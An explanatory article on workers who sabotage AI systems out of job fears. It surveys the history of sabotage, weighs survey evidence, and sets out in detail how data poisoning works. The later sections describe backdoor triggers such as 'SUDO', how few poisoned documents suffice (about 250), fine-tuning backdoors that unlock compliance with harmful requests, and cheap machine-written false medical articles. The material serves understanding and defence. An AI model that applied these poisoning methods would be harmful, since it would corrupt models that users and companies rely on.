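# Sabotage of AI systems by workers who fear for their jobs

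## What worker sabotage of AI is and where workers touch the data

Worker sabotage of AI is deliberate action by a worker meant to make an AI system work worse, or look worse than it is. AI systems learn from material that people produce, such as text, labels, ratings and records of how somebody handled a phone call. The person who supplies this material is sometimes the same person whose job the system may take over, and that person can add false or manipulated examples to it, which security researchers call data poisoning. A worker can also make a system look bad without changing the model, for example by marking good answers as useless during a trial so that management cancels the project. Evidence about such workers comes mostly from surveys, while evidence about the damage comes mostly from experiments by researchers whose own jobs were not at risk.

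### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage requires intent, but people often use the word for behaviour that lacks it. Refusing to use an AI tool, for example, leaves the tool unchanged and need not come from hostility. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when an evaluator could see them doing so, and performed worse as a result. They had some reason to worry about being judged. When rehired workers later rated other people's profiles, they marked a worker down slightly more for taking three additional AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. A manager who looks only at usage figures can't tell whether someone using the tool less is protecting a reputation or hoping the project fails.

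Withholding data is different from poisoning it. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, call it a data strike when people stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied. Poisoners keep supplying data but make it harmful. If a company detects and deletes the poisoned entries, it loses only that data, and the poisoning then has the same effect as a data strike. Employees usually withhold data by keeping what they know to themselves. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, note that workers begin to do this when they expect someone to reuse their knowledge against them.

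Some studies count withholding information and giving false information together, which affects their estimates. Serenko (2019), in *Knowledge sabotage as an extreme form of counterproductive knowledge behavior*, includes both giving colleagues wrong knowledge and concealing critical knowledge from them, and reports that over 40% of employees had done at least one of these. The saboteurs usually targeted co-workers, often in revenge, and rarely set out to harm the organisation, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common sabotage of AI is.

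Careless work is hard to distinguish from sabotage because a wrong label has the same effect on a model whatever the reason for it. An annotator (a person paid to label examples, write model answers or rate outputs) who clicks through a batch without reading it will also produce wrong labels. The pattern of errors gives some evidence of intent, since careless errors tend to be scattered, while errors meant to teach the model something are consistent with each other. But someone who just wants the model to be bad can scatter errors too.

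An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into an unapproved private chatbot account breaks a company rule and may leak data, but does not make any AI system work worse. If anything, the employee is too eager to use AI. A survey that includes such cases in its sabotage total is counting disobedience as sabotage.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Vincent and colleagues' examples of poisoning include Uber and Lyft drivers who gave false information about their availability. These drivers may have only wanted better terms from the software, and sabotage in the strict sense requires a wish to make it fail. Vincent and colleagues add that whether people see poisoning as sabotage or as political dissent depends on the society and the case, though the French trade unionists who popularized the word "sabotage" would not have distinguished between the two.

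### Wooden shoes and knitting frames

In *Sabotage*, the anarchist Émile Pouget traces the word to slang for clumsy work, done as if with blows of a wooden shoe, or *sabot*. Grammarphobia's *Sabotaging a language myth* (2010) says there is no evidence for the popular story that workers threw their shoes into the machinery. In 1897 Pouget sat on the committee that recommended sabotage to a congress of the General Confederation of Labour (CGT) in Toulouse, which adopted the committee's report unanimously. The printed report, *Boycottage et sabottage*, presents sabotage as the French form of a British tactic, "go canny", which is Scots for taking it easy. It argues that since employers call labour a commodity, they should get what they pay for: a buyer who pays four francs for a five-franc hat gets a worse hat, and an employer who pays badly should get bad work. Because workers on piece rates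 would cut their own wages by slowing down, the committee advised them to lower the quality of their work instead. It included damage to the employer's tools as an additional tactic. An annotator who submits bad labels on purpose fits the 1897 idea of sabotage better than a worker who throws a shoe into a machine.

Workers were breaking machines before the word "sabotage" existed. The Luddites, English textile workers named after an invented leader, Ned Ludd, began smashing knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. Many of them operated machines for a living, and the stocking frame was already more than two centuries old. In Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of their writings, explains that they did not object to machines as such. They wanted machines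 that made good products, run by people who had served an apprenticeship and earned decent wages, and they attacked manufacturers who used machines to get around those customs. The state sent troops. Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act*, of March 1812, made destroying a frame punishable by death and threatened to punish people who kept someone else's frames and failed to report damage within a day. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reports that 17 men were hanged after a special commission at York in January 1813 and others were transported to the colonies. A frame's owner could easily see that it had been smashed, whereas one false example among millions in an AI system's training data is hard to spot.

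### How a model takes in what workers supply

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with what the writer wrote, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One such step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

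The training procedure doesn't check whether an example is true. It treats whatever the example contains as the right answer, so a false example changes the parameters just as a true one does. The effect is spread across a great many parameters as small changes, so the model has no entry for the example that anyone could find and delete afterwards.

In retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages that match a question and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model uses these passages to answer, but its parameters do not change. Ekelhart and colleagues separate a *context layer*, everything a model receives while it is running, from a *parameter layer*, everything it has absorbed through training. Deleting a false document from the context layer stops the model from using it, but deleting a false training example does not change a model that has already learned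 from it. The known remedies are full retraining, which is expensive and needs a clean copy of the data, and methods for making a model "unlearn" something, which can damage its other abilities and are hard to verify.

Suppose an energy company wants an assistant to draft replies for its customer-service staff. It will almost certainly start from a model that has already been through *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Journalists, programmers, translators and people who answer questions on forums wrote that text, mostly with no thought of AI. A falsehood planted in it changes the model itself, and so affects every company that builds on the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of research on poisoning, that developers collect data from outside sources they cannot vouch for because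 gathering and labelling data takes so much time and money. The energy company's own staff can hardly affect the data at this stage, unless the company continues the pre-training on its internal documents.

Workers have many opportunities to influence *fine-tuning*, the later training on a smaller set of chosen examples that adapts a model to a task. The examples here are good support conversations. Annotators write some of them, and the company's own support agents produce the rest by doing their jobs. In one rollout that Ekelhart and colleagues describe, an assistant learned from the conversations of successful support workers and spread their habits through a workforce of more than 5,000. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. A false conversation in such a set changes the model itself. Sometimes engineers leave the original parameters unchanged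 and train an adapter, a small add-on set of parameters. The company can then discard the whole adapter, but it cannot remove one agent's contribution from it.

The next kind is *preference data*, records of which of two or more model answers a person judged better. Annotators produce these records by comparing answers all day, while support agents can produce them without noticing. In the example that Ekelhart and colleagues follow through the system, an assistant proposes an unsuitable reply and a support worker replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The log keeps both versions, which together record a preference for the second. Developers can use many such records to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use its scores to train the assistant further. A false preference distorts the reward model, and the scores carry the error into the assistant's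 parameters. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant on the pairs, so the error enters its parameters directly.

The same correction can also take a second route, in which a quality team reviews it and approves it as an example, and software indexes it for *retrieval* the next time a similar customer writes in. The same store holds company policies and product pages, and may hold skill files, which are written task descriptions that an AI agent follows. Documentation writers, experienced support agents and reviewers have access at this point. A false entry changes only what the model reads, and whoever finds it can delete it, although copies may remain in indexes and caches.

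The last place where workers touch the data is *daily use*. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which an assistant helped human agents diagnose customers' problems and propose solutions, and the agents moved their conversations along faster. In a system like this, the agents and the customers supply the text. A false statement in a chat would mislead the model only during that chat if companies kept nothing, but many systems store memories between sessions, and logs can become training data. Ekelhart and colleagues describe how a correction can pass from a log entry into a preference dataset, then an adapter, and finally a successor assistant, becoming harder to attribute or reverse at every step. The distinction between training and retrieval therefore holds only for a given system at a given moment, because text that one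 assistant only reads may later be used to train its replacement.

### What a poisoner can aim at

In their survey, Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by aim. An *indiscriminate* attack tries to make the model wrong as often as possible. The energy company's assistant, for example, would get tariffs, dates and names wrong. A *targeted* attack makes the model give one chosen wrong answer to an ordinary question, such as a false deadline for hardship applications, and leaves its other answers intact. In a *backdoor* attack, the poisoned examples pair a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or pattern, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns the association and behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Most of the work in the survey concerns image classifiers, which can only choose a wrong category, whereas a language model can make any error that can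 be written in text.

Ordinary testing is best at catching general degradation. If the company tries the assistant on a few hundred sample questions before release, it will notice that many answers are bad. It will miss the false deadline unless someone happens to ask about it, and the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. A worker who fears replacement needs visible failures to make management lose faith in the tool, but those are the failures the company is looking for. A backdoor that nobody triggers would not protect any jobs and would be more useful to someone committing fraud.

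What a worker could do depends on their access, their knowledge and how much of the data they handle. Access determines whether they can get a falsehood into the model's parameters or only into the documents it reads when answering. It also limits the kind of falsehood they can introduce. A worker who writes example answers for training can include an invented policy, while one who only chooses between two answers cannot add a new claim and can at most favour a bad answer the model has already produced.

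The more an attacker knows about a system, the more precise the attack can be. Researchers often assume a "white-box" attacker who knows everything about the system. Cinà and colleagues defend this assumption as a worst case for testing defences but admit that it is not always realistic. An attacker without that knowledge usually has to collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, and hope that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the real model. Few support agents will do that. But an agent who has answered the same questions for years knows better than an outsider which inputs the model will face, and some attacks work only if the attacker knows this in advance.

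A worker's share is the portion they supply of everything the model learns from. It limits the poisoning rate, which is the proportion of the training data that is poisoned. Two hundred false conversations make up 20% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 and 0.002% of a set of ten million. The poisoning rate matters a great deal for general degradation, because honest examples counteract the false ones, but for some backdoors the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more. In a workforce of 5,000, an agent who handles an average number of conversations supplies 0.02% of the transcripts. The colleague who maintains the document store may have written the only page on hardship exceptions, in which case they supply everything the assistant retrieves on that subject.

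## How many workers say they do it, and why

Journalists usually take their figures on AI sabotage from two surveys by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, and Workplace Intelligence, a research firm. For the first, Writer (2025) questioned 800 employees and 800 executives. According to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025), 31% of the employees, and 41% of the millennial and Gen Z employees, said they were sabotaging their company's generative AI strategy. Writer (2026) questioned 1,200 of each group between December 2025 and January 2026, and 29% of employees and 44% of Gen Z employees admitted to sabotage. The fall from 31% to 29% is too small to show a trend. Even between random samples of these sizes, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four points.

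### What Writer counted

Both totals cover sabotage of a company's AI *strategy*, which is a much broader category than sabotage of an AI system. An employee who ignores the approved chatbot and pays for a better one is arguably undermining the strategy without sabotaging the chatbot.

The acts that employees reported in 2025 fall into quite different categories under the strict definition of sabotage:

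| Act | Share of employees, 2025 | Does it make the AI work or look worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Entered company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | No, it breaks a rule and may leak data |
| Used AI tools that the employer does not permit | 20% | No |
| Knew of an AI security leak and did not report it | 16% | Not in itself |
| Refused AI tools, AI outputs or AI training | within "1 out of 10" | No, this is refusal |
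| Tampered with performance metrics so that AI seemed to underperform | within "1 out of 10" | Yes |
| Deliberately produced low-quality output | within "1 out of 10" | Yes, if the aim is to discredit the AI |

The three largest percentages add up to 63%, so many people must have done more than one of these things. If the 31% includes everyone who had done at least one act on the list, then people who had put company information into an unapproved tool account for at least 27 of those 31 percentage points, and at most 4% of employees were counted only for other acts.

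The relevant figure here is the "1 out of 10", but it is ambiguous because Writer's sentence joins tampering, poor work, refusing tools and refusing training with "or". One employee in ten may have done at least one of the four, in which case 10% is a ceiling for tampering and deliberately poor work combined, and the real share could be far lower. Or about one in ten may have done each, which would put the combined share of those two between 10% and 20%. EMARKETER's *GenAI adoption faces employee sabotage, power struggles between departments* drops the other three acts and reports that one worker in ten tampered with metrics. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* keeps most of the list together and describes the 31% more carefully, as people who admitted to behaviour that "could be classed as sabotage".

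Writer's press release for 2026 gives three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. None of them meets the strict definition. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training, ignoring company guidelines and, "in extreme cases", tampering with performance metrics. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) also mentions deliberately poor work, but says employees tampered with "performance reviews", which would normally mean assessments of people. The release has no separate percentage for any of these acts.

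The 2026 sabotage total cannot be a simple count of people who did the things Writer lists as sabotage. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 29% of employees admitted to sabotage, but 35% had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, which is Writer's first example of sabotage. At least 6% of employees had therefore done this without being counted as saboteurs. Presumably they did not think of it as working against their employer, or the questionnaire asked about it separately. If Writer calculated the 2025 total in the same way, the estimate above of how many people were counted because of data leaks no longer holds, and we know even less about what the 31% had done.

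No act on either list involves training data. Deliberately poor work comes closest, because a company may later train a model on its employees' writing or add that writing to a document store for retrieval. But someone who hands in a bad AI-written report to make the tool look bad may not intend this, and may not know whether the company keeps the report.

### The seller and the sample

TechCentral describes the 2026 study as commissioned by Writer, and Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents it as work for a client. Writer sells an AI platform that a company's IT department can supervise, and its article on the 2026 results claims that its customers earn an average return of 333%. This commercial interest shows in the study's definition of sabotage, which includes using unapproved tools. An unapproved tool is usually another company's chatbot, so Writer counts the use of rival products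 as sabotage and then offers an approved product as the remedy. Nothing suggests that either firm invented answers.

The sample also leaves out many of the people this subject is about. Employees had to be using generative AI at work to take part in 2026, and IAPP's *Survey explores how employees really feel about workplace AI* describes the 2025 respondents as active users too. This excludes workers who refuse AI altogether, which should lower the figure for refusal. The 2026 employees were also non-technical. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) divides the whole sample about equally between human resources, finance, legal, marketing, sales and "CS" (probably customer service or customer success). That leaves out programmers, as well as annotators, who have the most direct access to training data.

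Most of the news coverage leaves out that, in the same breakdown, executives make up 50% of the 2,400 respondents, managers 25% and individual contributors 25%. Half of the "employees" were therefore managers, and only about 600 respondents had nobody reporting to them.

Gen Z made up 20% of all respondents, or 480 people. If all of them were employees rather than executives, about 211 of the 348 people who admitted to sabotage were Gen Z, and the rate among older employees was 19%. The age gap could exist because younger workers are more hostile to AI, or because they are more in the habit of using a favourite chatbot on their own phone, which Writer counts as sabotage. The youngest workers are also usually the most junior, and the published numbers don't separate age from rank.

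Employees who "sabotage" AI in Writer's sense can also be fond of it. In the 2025 survey, 77% of employees using generative AI identified as an "AI champion", someone who promotes it to colleagues. All the respondents were users and 31% admitted to sabotage, so at least 8% must have been both champions and saboteurs. In the same survey, 35% of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their company did not offer the ones they preferred.

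### The reasons respondents gave

Fear that AI would take their job was the most common reason workers gave for sabotage in the 2026 survey, but most who admitted to sabotage did not choose it. Angelo reports that 30% did, while 28% chose security risks, 26% a loss of creativity or value within the company, and 26% a badly executed company strategy. ITPro adds that 20% said AI had increased their workload. These shares add up to 130%, so respondents could choose more than one reason.

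Just under 9% of employees (30% of 29%), or roughly 100 of the 1,200 people surveyed, both admitted to some form of sabotage and cited fear of losing their job. This is the survey's closest estimate of how many workers sabotage AI because they fear for their jobs, but it is too high because it includes everyone who used an unapproved chatbot and cited that fear. An unknown share of the 9% tampered with metrics or produced bad work because they feared replacement.

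Workers probably have different reasons for different acts. The 28% who named security are more likely to have refused to use AI than to have pasted company secrets into a public chatbot, which would itself create a security risk. Fear of replacement explains refusal or bad work much better than it explains paying for a private subscription. Testing this would require the reasons broken down by act, but the coverage gives them only for all saboteurs together.

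The wording of the question may have shaped the answers. In 2025 Writer asked, "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" To give a reason, someone who had used an unapproved tool to finish a report on time would have had to accept that they were working against the company. Writer wrote that some respondents were dissatisfied with their company's AI tools and others had broader fears of being replaced or valued less. Charles Radclyffe, the founder of a software company, told ITPro that much of what people label sabotage is "simply a rational human response" to the way employers introduce AI, and that staff turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones are not very good. He sells to the same market, but the finding that 35% pay for their own tools gives his explanation some support.

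UC Today also points out that the workers who blamed poor strategy were judging what their company had given them, which has little to do with anxiety. Many executives would agree with them, since 75% of those in Writer's 2026 survey called their own company's AI strategy "more for show" than real guidance.

### Gartner's three types and its forecast

At the end of November 2026, Gartner, a research and advisory firm, warned companies about "AI sabotage" as a new business risk. *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’* (Lee, 2026), a Korean news article, describes three types. Some employees pretend to go along with AI but feign clumsiness with it and keep working as they always have. Some secretly use personal tools that the company has not approved, a practice called shadow AI. Others deliberately distort the instructions they give an AI system, or leave out data it needs, to make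 its results worse.

Only the distorted instructions are clearly sabotage. Feigning clumsiness is mostly a way to avoid using the tool without openly refusing, though it becomes sabotage if the employee wants management to conclude that the tool is too hard to use. Even distorted instructions spoil only a single answer, unless the company later trains a model on its logs.

Lee reports a forecast that companies will fail to recover about half of their AI investment by 2028 because of employee resistance. People Matters' *3 in 10 employees admit sabotaging AI adoption at work, report finds* says that companies could fail to recover half if resistance undermines the rollout. Only the conditional version is easy to defend, because companies can also lose money on AI when the tool is bad, nobody needed it, or the work was never suited to it. A forecast that blames resistance for losing half the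 investment would have to rule out these other causes.

Gartner's evidence that sabotage is common is also not fully independent. People Matters notes that Gartner's report cites Writer's 29% figure, so a reader who sees both companies named in a news story could easily mistake one finding for two.

Gartner (2025) had argued nearly the opposite in December 2025, when it announced that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. It attributed disappointing returns not to workforce resistance, which executives often blame, but often to executives rushing AI into the company with little thought for the people who would use it. In its July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 37% did not use AI, although they could, because their co-workers were not using it.

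The mood may have changed during 2026. People Matters reports that the share of employees who actively use AI *and* view it positively fell from 23% in the first quarter to 19% in Gartner's latest figures. The gap between this 19% and the 65% who were excited about AI does not show that enthusiasm collapsed, because being excited is a much lower bar than actively using AI and liking it. The four-point drop is also far from evidence that anyone is giving AI systems bad instructions.

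### Fear and refusal among call-centre staff

Workers who see AI arriving in their own occupation report much more fear and refusal than the office staff Writer surveyed. Lee describes a December 2025 Korean report on AI in public and financial call centres, which included a survey of 169 union members at the National Health Insurance Service's customer centre. Of these, 78.1% said they tend to refuse the company's demands to use AI, and 88.8% expected their job to disappear because of AI, so at least two-thirds must have given both answers.

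These workers hold the kind of support conversations that an AI assistant learns from, so their answers are more relevant here than those of a marketing manager with a private chatbot account. But all 169 are members of a union at one employer, so the percentages can't be generalised to call centres as a whole. They also reported refusal rather than sabotage. An organised workforce that can refuse openly has less need to sabotage in secret, though the survey does not test that.

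The two answers do not show that fear caused the refusal, either. Staff might refuse a tool because it gets callers' questions wrong and fear for their jobs because management has announced cuts. In another union survey that Lee reports, of 1,078 workers in the Korean games industry, 80.3% said AI had made their work more efficient and 77.3% felt that it made their jobs insecure. More than half must have held both views, so many people who are afraid of AI still use it and find it helpful.

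In the United States, a survey of 1,005 workers by Software Finder in June 2026 points to the same mixture. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that half of the respondents said they actively resisted new AI tools, and 45% said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable. It also reports that 13% had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. This corrupts the company's records in a way that doesn't serve a saboteur, because it makes the tool look more useful than it is and might lead an employer who trusts the usage figures to buy more of it.

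Workers who resist AI have a reason to hide it. In Writer's 2026 survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% warned that such employees would not be considered for promotion. A worker who refuses openly for fear of being replaced may therefore lose the job they want to protect, so pretending to comply is safer. Deliberate sabotage would also be safe only as long as nobody noticed it.

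### Whether the fear is well founded

The employment data of 2026 offer little evidence that AI is destroying jobs across the economy, and somewhat more that it is hurting the workers exposed to it. Lichtenberg describes a study by Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, that covers 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to identify occupations that use AI heavily, then compared changes in pay and employment after 2023 in those occupations with changes elsewhere. Real wage growth in the exposed occupations slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to the others, but there was no statistically significant effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter had a relative wage loss of 10.7%, while the best-paid quarter had no significant loss.

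So a low-paid worker in an exposed job could be right to feel threatened but wrong about the form the threat takes. The study is clearly limited, because it measures exposure through the users of one company's model, matched fewer than half of about 800 occupations, and uses data that stop before 2026. The current American unemployment rate of 4.2%, which Lichtenberg quotes from an essay by Anthropic's head of economics, does not look like a jobs crisis.

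UC Today reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found AI to be the leading reason employers gave for cuts in March 2026, for the first time since it began tracking. But employers have reasons to prefer a flattering explanation. ITPro's *Replacing workers with AI?* cites research by Oxford Economics suggesting that firms use AI as an excuse for weak demand and poor financial performance.

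IT-Online's *AI set to drive a net increase in jobs by 2030* (2026) reports Gartner's estimates that 2.2 million jobs were lost and 1.6 million gained worldwide because of AI in 2026, and that executives put off creating another 1.3 million. Gartner expects a net gain by 2030, with between 0.4% and 1.8% of workers losing a job as a direct result of AI. These are a consultancy's estimates, and global figures can hide losses in particular workplaces. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, replaced more than 40 customer-service workers with a chatbot, then reversed the cuts when the chatbot could not do the job well enough. Those workers would have been right to fear for their jobs, even though so few losses would barely affect national statistics.

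### What self-reports can establish

People lie on questionnaires about misconduct. Some workers who have tampered with metrics will deny it, even to a survey firm, because tampering could get them fired. Others will exaggerate, because claiming sabotage is satisfying if you are angry at your employer.

Careless answers can also outnumber honest ones when an act is rare. Suppose that one employee in a hundred tampers with metrics and admits it, and that another five in a hundred rush through the survey without reading, each with an even chance of ticking the tampering box. The survey would then show 3.5% tampering, but more than two-thirds of the people in that figure would not have tampered. For a common act such as using an unapproved chatbot, the same five careless respondents would barely change the result. Writer's figures on unapproved tools therefore deserve more trust than its figures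 on tampering or deliberately bad work.

Self-reports are better evidence about attitudes than about behaviour. Noise is unlikely to explain why 88.8% of a call-centre group expected to lose their jobs, or why 30% of admitted saboteurs named that fear. But a single survey can't show that the fear led to the sabotage, because people choose their reasons afterwards and may prefer one that sounds respectable. It would help to follow the same workers over time, measuring their fear before an AI rollout and checking the quality of their work after it.

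Respondents also cannot know whether their sabotage worked. If an employee produced a bad report to discredit an AI assistant, the manager may have blamed the assistant or the employee. The executives in Writer's survey are no better placed to judge. The 76% who call employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future are reporting a worry, and they use "sabotage" to cover both tampering with metrics and skipping a training course.

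## How false data changes a model

To train a model is to look for the parameters that give the lowest average error over all the training examples, and a false example has the same weight in that average as an honest one. For N examples the average is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

where θ is the parameters, zᵢ is the i-th example and ℓ is the model's error on it. In a language model the error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a 90% chance has an error of 0.11 on it, and a model that gave it a 1% chance has an error of 4.6.

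If somebody adds m false examples to n honest ones, the average splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_honest(θ) + ε L_false(θ), where ε = m / (n + m)

L_honest and L_false are the average errors on the honest and false examples, and ε is the poisoning rate. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) uses this form to study how fast a model's quality falls as ε grows. Training minimizes only the total error, so parameters that fit the honest examples badly can still give a lower total if they fit the false ones much better. Often there is no trade-off, because the two groups concern different things and the model can fit both.

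### Outvoting the honest examples

Take the energy company's assistant again, and a single type of question, such as how long a customer may delay a payment. Twenty honest conversations in the fine-tuning set give one answer, and m false conversations give another. If the model could adjust its answer to this question without touching anything else, its average error would be lowest when the probability q of the false answer equals the false share of these conversations:

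q = m / (20 + m)

With 21 false conversations, q is 21/41, or 51%, and software that always picks the likelier answer will give the false one. Fewer are needed for questions that come up less often. If only two honest conversations deal with customers who depend on medical equipment at home, three false ones bring q to 60%. If the false conversations contain an invented word that appears in no honest conversation, a single false one brings q to 100%.

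False conversations can change a chatbot's answers even when honest ones outnumber them. Many chatbots draw their answers at random according to learned probabilities, so five false conversations against twenty honest ones would produce the false answer in a fifth of replies.

To make the assistant generally wrong, a poisoner needs more false examples than honest ones on most questions. With 1,000 types of question and 20 honest examples of each, that takes up to 21,000 false examples, and if the company doubles its honest data, the poisoner has to double the false data too. General degradation therefore depends on the poisoning rate. A backdoor triggered by an invented word depends only on the number of false examples, because the company can add a million honest conversations without adding one that contains the word. A false answer to a rare question depends on the poisoning rate among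 the few examples about that question, which can be very high even when the rate in the whole dataset is tiny.

### Where real networks depart from the count

In a real network, every example changes the same parameters. A customer's message with an invented word in it is still mostly an ordinary message, and training on ordinary messages makes an ordinary reply more likely. Honest examples therefore weaken a backdoor even though none of them contains the trigger, and one false example is not enough to create one. Training also proceeds in small steps and usually stops well before the error is as low as it could be, so an example used only once may have little lasting effect. The formula also ignores order, but a network trained on the false examples first and the honest ones afterwards can end up different from one trained in the reverse order.

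The vote count is also misleading about general quality, since it suggests that nothing happens until the false examples reach a majority. In fact the damage starts at once and grows gradually. Halder and colleagues work out how fast. Let θ₀ be the best parameters for the honest data. A little poison moves the best parameters to approximately

θ₀ − ε H⁻¹ g

where g is the slope of the false examples' error at θ₀, and H describes how sharply the honest error curves there. The shift is proportional to ε. But θ₀ lies at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat, and near the bottom the height rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². A tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the harm. They prove that this holds whenever the error functions are smooth enough and the honest optimum is a proper minimum.

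Their trained language models did not follow that rule. Halder and colleagues corrupted a controlled share ε of the training text and measured the increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase Δ on honest text roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C εᵃ, but the exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Their explanation is that much of what a language model has to learn appears only in rare examples. A training procedure that lets rare examples strongly influence the model lets false ones do so too, and the best balance between learning from rare examples and resisting false ones produces a fractional exponent below 2. They can derive this exactly for a simplified linear model and call the extension to language models a hypothesis. To measure general damage at all, they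 had to use higher poisoning rates than researchers use for backdoors.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Halder and colleagues cite a 2012 attack by Biggio and others as early work on data poisoning. It targeted support vector machines, which are classifiers simpler than language models. Later researchers who poisoned the pre-training data of language models usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Because developers train larger models on more text, an attacker would need more false documents to reach that percentage, so larger models looked safer.

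Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in all.

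A poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred tokens picked at random. A model that had learned the backdoor wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced a string of unrelated word fragments. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, since gibberish is much harder to predict than prose. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

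The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was no better protected than the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, as one would expect from the invented-word case.

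In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. They continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which workers can more easily reach. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's customer interface, again with a trigger for German. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used a trigger that made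 the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the outcome. However, most of the extra data was harmless instructions. They always matched the number of honest refusals to the number of poisoned examples, so the honest data most relevant to the backdoor did not grow with the rest. The result shows that unrelated honest data dilutes a backdoor very little, but it is weaker evidence about what happens if a company adds many more honest examples of the behavior the attacker wants to change.

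The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues made the training steps smaller. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of examples used for one step, made each of them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly undid the backdoor. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough to create the backdoor but 20 were not, even though 20 had some effect at the start. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this difference.

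The number 250 has become well known, and Poison Fountain, a campaign to spoil the data that AI companies collect from the web, cites the study. But the number was measured for one very simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in a certain situation, needs more data.

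### False medical articles

Someone can make a model repeat a falsehood without using a trigger. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues (2025) trained models on The Pile, a large public collection of text, with false medical articles mixed in. According to the study's supplement, a chatbot wrote 50,000 such articles of about 600 tokens each for less than $100. The researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens, including runs with 0.5% and 1% false text, and 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens.

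The lowest dose was 0.001% of the training tokens. For a model trained on 104.7 billion tokens, that is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 of the false articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the medical literature, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% at this dose, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

The test prompts in the supplement are plain, although the review describes them as adversarial. They are openings for the model to continue, such as a disease name followed by "treatment", or "side effects of" followed by a vaccine name. People asking about their health could easily type the same words. Human reviewers read hundreds of the completions and judged whether they could harm a patient.

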